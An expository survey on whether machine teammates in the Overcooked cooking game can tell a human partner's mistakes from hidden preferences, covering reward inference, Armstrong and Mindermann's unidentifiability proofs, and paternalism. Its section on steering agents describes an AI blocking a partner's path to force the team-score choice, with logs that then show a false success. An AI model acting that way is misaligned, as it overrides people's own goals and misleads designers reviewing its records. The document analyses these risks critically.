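# Mistaking a Human Partner's Different Goals for Poor Play

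## The problem of a machine teammate that corrects a person's play

A machine teammate is a computer program or robot that works with people on a task whose result they share. Much research on such agents aims to make them adapt to a partner by working out what the partner is doing and fitting their own part around it. Some researchers instead train agents to steer a partner by acting to change what the partner does or plans, in the hope that the team then does better. The measure of "better" is the team score, a reward for the joint task that the designer defines in advance.

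When a person does badly by the team score, they may be making an error, meaning that another available choice would serve their own aims better. Nudging them toward that choice then helps. But they may instead want something the designer left out of the score, and then the same nudge steers them away from a choice they had reason to make. An agent that sees only the person's moves can be unable to tell the two cases apart.

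### A cook who keeps fetching tomatoes

Carroll, Shah and colleagues turned the video game Overcooked into a simple test of how well people and machines coordinate in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. At each tick, a cook may step up, down, left or right, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them, such as by taking an onion from a dispenser or dropping it into a pot. Three onions become a soup after twenty ticks, and each soup delivered to the serving counter earns both players the same 20 points. The pair try to serve as many soups as they can before time runs out.

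The original kitchen had only onions, and *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) added tomatoes. One of its kitchens has orders for a soup of three onions and a soup of three tomatoes. A mixed soup is worth nothing, and the tomatoes are so far away that tomato soup takes many extra moves, so the pair would score best by cooking only onion soup. Suppose the human twice walks past the onions and comes back with a tomato. At least four explanations fit: a slip, a false belief about the kitchen, a liking for tomatoes, or something that keeps the person away from the onions.

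*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In one of Norman's examples, he means to drive to the fish store, but the route is almost the same as the way home, and he drives home out of habit. Similarly, a player who has just spent an hour in a kitchen with the onions at the far end may walk to the far end of a different kitchen. Norman observes that people catch many of their slips as they make them, so the machine need only keep the pot free for a moment, and perhaps leave an onion on the counter, while the person recovers. If the person picks tomatoes ten times in a row, however, a slip is a poor explanation.

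A person with a false belief does what they meant to do but is wrong about the kitchen. They may think that nobody has ordered onion soup, or that tomato soup pays double. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) starts from the idea that actions which look poor in the real world may be close to the best ones in the world as the person imagines it. An agent can help by correcting the belief, say by serving an onion soup where the person can see the points arrive. It can also work out what result the person wanted and act to bring that about, as Reddy and colleagues propose. A newcomer may have no settled belief and be fetching tomatoes to find out what happens. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which someone tries several film genres before deciding that they like thrillers best.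 An assistant that cut the experiment short would not help them.

The person may instead like tomatoes or hate onions. Yu and colleagues consider this reasonable and hold that an assistive agent should go along with it. The helpful agent then fetches tomatoes too, and the pair serve fewer soups than they could have. A preference or side goal that drives the person but isn't part of the team score is called a hidden objective. It may have little to do with taste, as when the player is bored with onions or wants to practise the longer route.

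The remaining explanation is an unmodelled constraint, a limit on what the person can or may do that the agent does not represent. In a real kitchen, the onions might be on a high shelf and the cook might have a bad shoulder. In the game, a key might stick, or the agent itself might keep blocking the aisle. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping because it is the only packet they noticed. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheap packet concludes that they like flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The robot is wrong about the choice set, the options the person was choosing among. The agent in the kitchen would likewise conclude that its partner loves tomatoes and start carrying tomatoes over, when the partner would have welcomed an onion.

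So one and the same walk across the kitchen may call for waiting, informing, joining in, or fetching onions on the person's behalf.

### How a partner comes to count as "suboptimal"

Engineers usually begin with a reward function rather than with these explanations. A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen in the task, such as 20 for a served soup and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that let a program find, by trial and error, a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

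Once the designer has fixed the team score, they look for the best joint plan, which is the pair of policies that together earn the highest score. In a small kitchen, a program can compute something close to this plan directly. The planner that Carroll and colleagues wrote first computes the best way for both cooks to move from any starting positions to any others, then searches for the quickest sequence of chores such as "get an onion" and "serve the dish". It carries out one step, observes what the human did, and computes a new plan for both cooks. It would therefore assign a human who prefers tomatoes to the onions again at every step, however many tomatoes they had already carried. Where direct computation is too slow, the agent learns a plan by playing with copies of itself.

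Anything the human does that earns less than the best plan then counts as a loss. Carroll and colleagues use the phrase "human suboptimality" for what keeps a team that includes a person from scoring as high as two copies of a trained agent. The phrase does little harm when the kitchen has only onions, but when it also has tomatoes, calling someone's play suboptimal means making a claim about what they want.

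The usual measure of such a loss is regret, the value lost by following one course instead of the best one:

regret by R = (most R the player could have earned) − (R the player did earn)

A player's regret depends on which reward R stands for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure a learner's regret by the learner's own reward function, while the kitchen planner measures it by the team score. A cook who detests onions has a large regret by the team score but may have none by their own reward. Anyone who calls that cook suboptimal without saying by which measure has assumed that the two rewards are the same. Yu and colleagues find this assumption in the standard way of training such agents. An agent whose practice partners all pursue the game's reward never has to work with anyone who pursues something else.

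Psychologists who study error take a different approach, based on the person's own intentions. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, asks whether the person meant to act, whether the action went as planned, and whether the plan achieved what they wanted. If the action did not go as planned, it was a slip, or a lapse if memory failed; if the plan was inadequate, it was a mistake. A cook who wants tomato soup, fetches tomatoes and makes the soup has made no error in Reason's sense, whatever the score. Reason's wider scheme also has a category for violations, such as deliberate shortcuts. *OntoPret* (2025), a proposed vocabulary for machines that interpret human behaviour, adopts it on the ground that an agent must tell a deliberate departure from a slip before it can respond properly.

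Engineers call this problem reward misspecification, a term that places the fault in the machine rather than the player. It means a gap between the reward an agent optimizes and what the people concerned want. The tomato cook may be an example.

### Working back from behaviour to wants

Instead of taking the person's reward for granted, an agent can try to infer it from what they do. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, liken to the economists' practice of reading preferences off choices. The inference needs a model of how wants turn into actions. The simplest is that people always do what is best for them, and since people plainly don't, most researchers allow for some noise. The usual model is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

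P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Here s is the situation and a is an action. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take that action now and act as well as possible afterwards. The sum runs over every action a′ open to them, so the probabilities add up to one. The person is more likely to choose better actions but has some chance of choosing any action.

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the modelled person picks the best action. At 0 they choose at random, and at very large values they almost always pick the best one. If one action is worth one point more than another, the person picks it about 2.7 times as often when β is 1, and about 20 times as often when β is 3. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that some papers use the inverse, so that a large number means a careless person. Researchers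 also tend to set one β for everything a person does, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticizes in work on training AI models from human judgements.

The formula can explain the player's behavior in the kitchen in more than one way. An agent that computes Q from the team score can explain the tomatoes only as noise, so it lowers its estimate of β and concludes that the player is careless. If the agent allows for a taste for tomatoes, it can keep β high and conclude that the player knows what they want. It can account for a false belief only if the designer computes Q for the kitchen as the person imagines it, and for a constraint only if the designer removes the use of onions from the list of available actions. Otherwise the agent will mistake both for carelessness or taste. Even slips fit the formula imperfectly, because it makes serious errors rarer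 than minor ones, whereas Norman's drive home followed a habit, and habits don't depend on how serious the error is.

An agent can consider only some of the goals a person might have. These goals make up its hypothesis space, which the designer chooses. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a household robot whose owner pushes its arm down because they want cups kept close to the table. None of the goals the robot can represent involves distance from the table, so it cannot infer why the owner is pushing, however often they do it. Bobu and colleagues point out that a designer who chooses a class of objectives implicitly assumes it includes the person's real one. If the goals the kitchen agent can consider differ only in how much they favour speed over avoiding collisions,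 it cannot learn that its partner likes tomatoes, however much evidence it sees.

### Adapting to a partner and steering one

An adapting agent accepts what its partner is doing and plans around it. Carroll and colleagues describe a human who stands near a finished soup and the plates. In the ideal plan for this layout, the human works on the next pot while the machine delivers the soup, but the human seems to be going for a plate. An agent that expects the human to follow the ideal plan also heads for a plate, and the two get in each other's way. An agent that adapts works on the next pot and lets the human deliver the soup.

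A machine teammate can go further and steer the person's play. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) say they want to improve people's suboptimal behaviour "rather than simply accounting for it". In a cooking game, their agent might set a plate down beside the person to tempt them into plating, or stand between the person and an ingredient. If it blocks the way for long enough, the person may avoid that ingredient for the rest of the game, even after the path is clear.

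The team score can count twice in training such an agent. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) builds a pool of simulated teams and gives each team m a quality grade S(m), between 0 and 1, based on how well it scores. A second program estimates p(m), how strongly the play so far resembles each team. Adding up p(m) × S(m) over the pool gives a grade for the current play. During training, the agent earns a bonus, on top of the game's points, whenever this grade rises over the next few steps. A team that cooked tomatoes for pleasure would have a low S(m), so the agent would earn its bonus for drawing play away from that style. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that the patterns their method learns may leave out the kinds of cooperation people would prefer.

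Steering can still help a player. If someone wants points and wrongly believes that tomato soup earns double the points, an agent that changes their mind helps them more than one that carries tomatoes for them. Hong and colleagues compare the agent in this role to a coach, and call influence a "double-edged sword", because an agent that doesn't know what people value can make them do worse while pushing them to do "better".

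### Needless corrections and missed errors

An agent can correct someone whose play was right for their own goal. The person then fails to reach that goal, and the team may lose as well. For example, if the agent keeps adding onions to a pot that already holds tomatoes, the soup matches neither order and earns nothing. The person may also stop trusting the agent and ignore it even when it is right. Reason observes that false alarms do much to erode operators' trust in their warning systems, and a teammate's repeated objections to deliberate choices are similar to false alarms.

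A needless correction is also hard to detect afterwards. Suppose the agent blocks the way to the tomatoes until the player gives up and cooks onions. The team then makes soup faster and scores higher, so a designer reading the log would count the correction as a success. The agent's records are misleading in the same way, because they now show a partner who fetches onions.

The opposite failure is to leave a real error uncorrected. In the kitchen, this means the team delivers fewer soups and a player with a false belief keeps it. Elsewhere the harm can be much greater. One of Reason's examples of a slip is a physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5. An assistant that treated the dose as the doctor's deliberate choice would let a tenfold overdose through.

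When an agent fails to correct a person's mistake, the team score drops, provided that the score measures what the person was trying to do. A designer who tunes the agent on that score alone will therefore notice many of the mistakes it missed but few of the times it overrode what the person wanted, and will tend to make it intervene more often than its partners would like. If the agent needs stronger evidence before it intervenes, it overrides fewer of the person's wishes but misses more mistakes. The right balance for a soup game, where a wasted trip loses a few points and the player is there to have fun, would be a bad one for a hospital pharmacy.

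## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

An agent that watches its partner fetch tomatoes can weigh explanations for the partner's behaviour with Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies that by the chance of the observed move if the explanation were true, and rescales the results so that they add to one. In the tomato kitchen, the agent can soon discard some explanations this way, but it cannot decide between others however long it watches.

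### Three tomatoes in numbers

Suppose the player chooses between an onion and a tomato on each trip. The option that looks better to them is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and they follow the noisy rationality formula with β = 2. They take the better-looking option with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1), which is about 0.88, and the other with probability 0.12. A player who wants points and knows the kitchen takes a tomato 12% of the time, and a player who likes tomatoes takes one 88% of the time. A player who wants points but wrongly thinks that tomato soup is quicker also takes one 88% of the time, because the tomato looks better to them.

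If the agent expects most partners to be well-informed and playing for points, some to be misinformed, and a few to like tomatoes, its probabilities change as follows.

| Explanation | Chance of a tomato | At the start | After 1 tomato | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants points, knows the kitchen | 0.12 | 75% | 29% | 1% | 0% |
| Wants points, thinks tomatoes are quicker | 0.88 | 20% | 57% | 79% | 80% |
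| Likes tomatoes | 0.88 | 5% | 14% | 20% | 20% |

Each tomato makes the well-informed point-seeker about seven times less likely relative to the other explanations, so three tomatoes nearly rule it out. The odds between the false belief and the preference stay at their starting value of 4 to 1, however many tomatoes follow, because both explanations predict every move equally well. The designer chose those odds before the game started, so the agent's estimate of whether its partner is mistaken is still the designer's guess.

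Behaviour can separate explanations that predict different behaviour. If the player cannot reach the onions, they will take a tomato on every trip. Each tomato therefore makes this explanation slightly more likely relative to the other two, and it would be refuted if the player took a single onion.

The agent could also test whether the player has a false belief or a preference by cooking an onion soup in front of them, so they can see how quick it is. If a misinformed player learns from this, they go back to taking tomatoes 12% of the time, while the tomato-lover stays at 88%. One more tomato would then shift the odds from 4 to 1 in favour of a false belief to nearly 2 to 1 in favour of a preference, and a second would make them about 14 to 1. But a misinformed player who looked away, or who put the quick soup down to luck, will keep fetching tomatoes just as the tomato-lover does. Once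 the agent allows for such players, some of the ambiguity returns, and the designer has to guess how common they are.

### Leaving the preference out

If the agent's hypothesis space leaves out the preference, the starting probabilities become 79% for the well-informed player and 21% for the misinformed one. After three tomatoes, the agent is 99% sure that its partner is wrong about the kitchen. The player has behaved exactly as before, but the probability once assigned to a liking for tomatoes has shifted to the misinformed player, the only remaining explanation that predicts tomatoes.

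If the designer also deletes the false belief and lets the agent estimate β, the best fit is β = 0, a player who chooses at random. The fit is poor, because a random player picks ten tomatoes in a row in about 0.1% of games, whereas a tomato-lover with β = 2 does so in 28%. But the agent has no better hypothesis, so it settles on randomness and again concludes that its partner plays badly, as it did with the false belief.

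### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that, without further assumptions, a designer cannot separate a person's mistakes from their preferences by considering every explanation of their behaviour, however much data the designer collects.

They describe a person by two things, a reward function R with values between −1 and 1 and a planner p. The planner is the process, with all its biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour. Applying it to the reward gives the person's policy π:

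p(R) = π

Two cooks who both want points may have the same R but different planners if one of them is forgetful. An assistant needs to learn R to help the person get more of it, but it can observe only π.

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the assistant already knows how the environment works and knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up. Their result therefore does not depend on a shortage of data. The assistant only has to split π into a planner and a reward, and any pair that produces π is a candidate.

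Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof, which they call trivial, is to let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Even complete knowledge of how someone plays therefore cannot rule out any reward. The person with the tomatoes may want tomatoes, points or an empty pot, as long as their planner is strange enough.

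Researchers already knew about milder ambiguities. An observer cannot tell a person's rewards from the same rewards doubled, but this does no harm because both rank the choices in the same order. A perfectly rational player's moves in one kitchen may also fit several rewards, but the observer can narrow these down by watching the player in other kitchens. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity comes from not knowing how rational the person is, and it may remain however many kitchens the observer tries.

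They put the point in terms of probability, too. To judge how well a reward explains some behaviour, an observer has to average over the planners the person might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all planners p, so the left-hand side cannot be calculated without P(p), an assumption about how likely each planner is. In the kitchen example, the 20% for a false belief and the 5% for a liking were that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's observation that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, with a person's behaviour as the "is" and what they want as the "ought".

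An assistant that cannot learn R might still look for a cautious course of action that does reasonably well whatever R turns out to be. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this with a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for agents with a corrupted reward signal. Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of following policy π when the true reward is R. For any policy π the assistant might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

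Under some reward, the assistant's regret is at least half the maximum possible. Suppose the assistant must hand its partner either an onion or a tomato. In the worst case, the partner values one at 1 and the other at −1 and receives the wrong one, for a regret of 2. An assistant that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 with such a partner. No other strategy can guarantee a lower expected regret, because an assistant that chooses onions more often does worse with a partner who values them at −1.

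The bound covers every conceivable reward, including ones that nobody has, so it limits what a designer can guarantee but does not determine how badly an assistant will usually do. With ordinary people and sensible assumptions about them, the typical loss could be much smaller than the bound.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

A planner that ignores its reward is an absurd account of a person, so the obvious reply is to reject such accounts. When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this rule would lead an assistant to the person's real reward. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both, known as Kolmogorov complexity.

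They then build three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any behaviour. In the kitchen, the first describes a player who wants nothing and fetches tomatoes automatically. The second describes a player who wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and always succeeds. The third describes a player who hates everything they do and picks the worst action every time. An assistant that believed either of the first two descriptions would never find a mistake to correct, while one that believed the third would find a mistake at every step.

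All three degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits π. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces π, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each degenerate pair consists of that program plus a few lines of code. The clockwork player, for instance, needs only the program and a reward of zero everywhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann also find a rival explanation that is harder to dismiss. It puts a minus sign in front of both the person's real planner and their real reward. The person now wants the opposite and pursues it in the opposite way, so the two changes cancel and the behaviour is the same. For example, a player who wants points and plans imperfectly is described as one who wants to lose points and is bad at losing them. The minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a reward from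 its negative.

The proofs of these results about simplicity assume that the programming language can express the few extra lines briefly. Someone could invent a language that gives the true pair a one-letter name and needs pages for every other pair, but nobody would know how to design it without already knowing which pair was true. Penalising a program's running time as well as its length doesn't let Occam's razor identify the true pair either, though the paper only sketches the proof of this. For two of the three degenerate pairs, that sketch needs an extra assumption about the form in which the planner receives its reward.

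The paper's remaining step is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so an assistant that favours simplicity would actively reject it. They argue that a true account of a person has to include the size of every bias. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true planner would have to reproduce that difference. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and within them, and even the same person may change their mind when the questions are asked in a different order. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer people's preferences from their behaviour without finding one.

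These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the simplest pairs that fit the behaviour. Human behaviour is itself complex, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by representing what the person wants and how they pursue it. The true pair would then be among the simplest, and nobody has ruled this out.

Even if the true pair were the shortest, an assistant would gain little. The degenerate pairs and the sign-flipped pair would be only a few lines longer, and a difference that small depends on the choice of programming language. At best, the true pair would be tied with others that imply very different kinds of help.

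Another objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where a law that lists everything that happens would also "explain" the history of the universe, yet Occam's razor works well enough. But a physicist who only wants to predict what happens next can use any theory that makes the right predictions. Likewise, an agent that only wants to predict where its partner will walk can use any of the pairs, since they all predict the same steps. A steering agent is meant to do better than its partner at getting what the partner wants, and for that the choice of pair matters.

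### Every fixed way of playing as a preference

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds the reward fixed and accounts for any behaviour by changing the planner. Yu and colleagues, who added the tomatoes to Overcooked, instead keep the planner rational and account for any behaviour by changing the reward.

Yu and colleagues define a "hidden-utility" game with two players. One tries to maximize the task reward, such as points for soup, and the other tries to maximize a hidden reward that only that player can see. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player could increase their own reward by changing policy alone. They prove a lemma that for any fixed policy, there is a hidden reward that makes it one player's part of an equilibrium.

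If the second player's hidden reward is zero for everything, no change of policy can earn them more, so whatever they do is optimal. The pair is then in equilibrium when the first player picks the best response. For a second player who always does the same thing in the same situation, a more informative choice is a hidden reward of 1 for each step of their usual routine.

The lemma covers only people whose way of playing is fixed. It doesn't cover a partner who starts with tomatoes and changes plan after seeing what the agent does, and people often do change. If a player's way of playing is fixed, any mistake can be explained as a preference. For example, the framework treats a player who walks into the same wall every time as having a hidden reward for doing so.

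Yu and colleagues use the lemma to build simulated partners with hidden rewards. They also prove that, with a suitable mix of hidden rewards, an agent trained on these partners would do almost as well with real people as an agent trained on those people directly. The theorem shows that such a mix exists, but not how to find it without knowing the people. In practice, they draw hidden rewards at random from a much smaller family, in which each game event, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, has its own weight. Whether a simulated player fetches tomatoes by mistake or because it prefers to may not matter for training a cooperative partner, but it does matter when an agent has to decide whether to talk its partner out of fetching them.

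Economists met the same problem when they tried to infer what people want from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares economists' methods with those of machine learning. In this literature, behaviour depends on a person's rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much they discount the future. Behaviour can settle little about these because they involve far more unknowns than the numbers needed to describe behaviour. In a kitchen with ten situations and two actions, ten probabilities, one for each situation, fully describe a player's behaviour, but by Rawat and Rust's count, the rewards, beliefs and discounting behind it take 211 numbers.

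They also construct a reward that fits any behaviour perfectly, by taking the logarithm of how often the person takes each action. For the player who takes tomatoes 88% of the time, a tomato is worth −0.13 and an onion −2.13. The noisy rationality formula with β = 1 turns these values back into 88% and 12%. The fit is perfect because the reward is the behaviour written in another form. An analyst who judged rewards by fit alone could not tell this one from the real one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the study of such ambiguities from rewards to world models, which include an agent's picture of how its surroundings work.

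### How people judge each other's mistakes

People routinely tell mistakes from preferences. Someone who sees a friend push a door marked "pull" assumes the friend has made a mistake. Observers also often agree on which is which, which would be odd if the problem had no solution.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. If people succeed in inferring each other's preferences, they must be relying on something beyond the behaviour they observe, and if they agree, they must be relying on much the same thing. Armstrong and Mindermann call these shared beliefs normative assumptions. They concern which rewards a person is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, most people assume that others want to get through doors. People may make such assumptions without noticing, but an engineer has to write them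 down, and which ones to adopt is a question for philosophers and economists as well.

An agent that asks the person still needs assumptions, though they may be milder. An answer such as "I thought tomatoes were quicker" is also behaviour, and to learn from it the agent has to assume that people usually know why they act and usually say so truthfully. Most designers would find that assumption easier to accept than a guess about how many cooks like tomatoes.

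Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the decision-maker. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds two kings. Combined with the cards on the table, her hand is three kings and two tens, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice could fold, but she calls, so the better hand will win the money.

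She may call because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she can expect to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a big hand, and she expects to lose because she has read his confidence as a sign of strong cards. The two rewards are exact opposites for this hand, but both lead her to call.

Now suppose Alice is a computer program and the observer can read the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The observer can tell which Alice is playing from the code, but not from her move.

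This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. For example, someone has to check that a variable labelled "chance of winning" does track the chance of winning. If Alice is human, the observer would first have to find the corresponding parts of her brain. Someone who knew her could instead watch her on other occasions, such as a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, and would probably find out what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that such an observer already makes many normative assumptions about how people behave.

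### What an observer can learn once some assumptions are in place

Later work mostly starts from this result and studies how much an observer can learn under a given assumption. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes the options as assuming a model of how the person behaves or learning one from data. Learning one by supervised methods requires training examples with known rewards, so somebody still has to say what the people in them wanted.

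If the observer assumes the right planner, the remaining ambiguity can be harmless. Skalse and Abate prove this for noisy rationality. With enough data from a person who behaves that way, an observer who knows how the kitchen works and how much the person discounts the future can learn a reward that ranks all possible policies in the same order as the person's own. The noise helps because the frequency of each choice shows how much better one option is than another, while a player who never slips usually reveals only which plan is best.

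The guarantee holds only in the kitchen where the observer learned the reward. Skalse and Abate show that if actions have even slightly different effects in a new kitchen, rewards that were interchangeable in the old one can recommend quite different behaviour. The guarantee also requires the person to plan the way the method assumes. If they don't, the method still returns a definite reward, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this may not be the person's actual reward. Other researchers have measured the damage, which can be large.

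Observers can also assume the reward and learn the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants to win the game. That assumption, along with some limits on the form the beliefs could take, let them use where players aimed their serves to infer what the players believed about their chances. An agent that assumes its partner wants a high team score likewise concludes that the tomatoes must reflect a false belief. Assuming that a player wants to win is safe for professionals in a tournament but much less safe for someone playing a cooking game for fun.

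Economists more often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about the world are correct. With further restrictions, they can then learn something about rewards, but the assumption rules out the misinformed tomato-fetcher. Rawat and Rust mention that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant. That result also depends on a model of how the person decides, so it does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann.

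In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) reach a more hopeful result using a different kind of data, a person's choices between short clips of behaviour. In their example, a robot should reach a treasure as quickly as possible, and the person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot heads left. A method that assumes the person's beliefs are correct infers that the person wants the robot to be at the left edge.

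Marklund and Van Roy give each clip a score with two parts:

score = (reward collected during the clip) + V(final situation)

V is the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of how well things will go from there. The false belief about the grid then becomes part of V and doesn't affect the reward. They prove that, under two axioms, if a reward and V together fit the person's choices between clips, that reward expresses what the person really wants.

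In the kitchen, asking a player to choose between two clips could separate a belief from a preference. The clips would be equally long and end with the kitchen in the same state and a served soup worth the same points, but one soup would be onion and the other tomato. A player who merely thinks tomatoes are quicker has no reason to favour either clip, because they can see how long each soup took, whereas a player who likes tomatoes will pick the tomato clip.

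Marklund and Van Roy assume two axioms. The first is that some reward function can represent the person's preferences over complete futures. The second is that the person imagines how each clip would continue, using the same picture of the future every time, and prefers the clip whose continuation they would like best. Someone who chose clips at random, or chose the opposite of what they wanted, would break the second axiom. The axioms in effect assume part of the planner but leave the beliefs free, which is enough to separate wrong beliefs from wants. An agent that only watches someone cook doesn't have such clips to learn from, though it could pause the game and show some.

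Without such data, an agent can keep considering several explanations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, estimating language models' preferences and the flaws in their decisions together. A stronger flaw with one preference can fit the decisions about as well as a weaker flaw with another, and the final estimate of the preferences averages over the possible flaws. A kitchen agent that worked this way would use its 79% and 20% probabilities in its decisions instead of concluding that its partner is mistaken. The averages still depend on the starting probabilities.

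Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use no starting probabilities. They collect all the rewards that fit what the agent knows into a "feasible set". They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one. They propose instead choosing the action whose worst loss over the whole set is smallest, and reporting that loss so the designer can decide whether it is acceptable.

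Suppose two reward functions remain possible for the tomato player. One gives 1 point for onions and 0 for tomatoes, and the other does the reverse. An agent that always brings onions risks losing a full point per trip. If it alternates between onions and tomatoes, it loses an average of half a point per trip under either reward function, and no other plan has a smaller worst-case loss. If the player then states a preference and the agent believes them, the agent can rule out one reward function and its loss falls to zero.

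Even the feasible set depends on which planner is assumed. Lazzati and Metelli define a different set for a person who always chooses best, one who chooses noisily, and one who falls short of the best by at most a fixed amount. A designer who assumes the wrong planner may exclude the person's real reward. Allowing every possible planner excludes no reward, but the worst-case loss then returns to at least half the maximum.

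## Philosophical and economic tests for calling a choice a mistake

Behaviour alone cannot show whether the tomato cook is mistaken, so the agent's designer has to bring in an outside standard. Philosophers and economists have proposed several, mostly for governments and doctors, who also have to decide when to interfere with a person's choice.

### Mistaken means and mistaken ends

Paternalism is interference with someone, without their consent, for their own good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, a weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, while a strong paternalist will also interfere with their ends. If a man is about to jump out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground, a weak paternalist may hold him back. If he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, the weak paternalist has to let him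 jump, because the man has unusual values but isn't wrong about any facts.

A player who wants points and wrongly thinks tomato soup earns double has chosen the wrong means. A player who likes tomatoes has a different goal, and an agent that pushes them toward onions is a strong paternalist at best and may not be acting for that player's good at all. If a second person on the team wants points, the agent may have a reason to push for onions, but then it is taking sides between two people, neither of whom has made a mistake.

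Means and ends are hard to separate in practice. The economist B. Douglas Bernheim distinguishes direct judgements, about what people want for its own sake, from indirect judgements, about how to get it. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, retells Bernheim's example of Norma, who prefers apples but picks a red box that turns out to hold a pear. Her indirect judgement about the box was wrong, but this doesn't call her preference for apples into question. Sunstein doubts that many real choices divide so clearly: "Friendship might be an intrinsic good; not so much apples." Norma may like apples because she thinks they are healthier, and she could be wrong about that. Similarly, a player may favour tomato soup because they expect the next level to require it, and would stop favouring it if they learned that it doesn't. An agent can therefore treat a want as an end only provisionally,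 as long as it knows of no fact that would change the person's mind.

Sunstein also leaves some room for overruling people's ends. He wants regulators to respect, by default, people's informed and reasonably unbiased choices about their own lives. But he would let regulators override those choices when, for example, people die early and get too little in return. Nothing in a cooking game seems serious enough to justify that.

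### Better off by whose judgement

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) is the best-known attempt to limit paternalism. A nudge predictably changes what people do by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives. An agent that leaves an onion on the counter is nudging its partner, but one that blocks the aisle to the tomatoes is not, because it has removed an option. Thaler and Sunstein argue that nudges meant to help the chooser should make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

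Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, compares such help to a GPS device, which finds a better route than the driver would but lets the driver choose the destination. In one of his easy cases, Luke wants to take his heart medicine but sometimes forgets, and he is glad that his doctor texts him reminders. A player who wants points but has the recipes wrong is in much the same position.

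Other people want help resisting their own impulses. Sunstein describes a smoker who has tried and failed to quit, and who is glad when the gruesome pictures on the packet put him off. The equivalent in the kitchen is a player who meant to practise onion soup but keeps going back to the tomatoes. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70% said they did. Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, replied that this was a very low threshold, and that the question's opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He would rather count the people who use a tool for restraining themselves. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, where a "panic button" for gamblers led to about 3,000 locked accounts a week. Neither figure would justify an agent in assuming that a partner who fetches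 tomatoes is giving in to temptation, unless the partner has said so.

Thaler and Sunstein's phrase settles whose judgement counts. It doesn't explain how to find that judgement when the person is choosing on wrong information.

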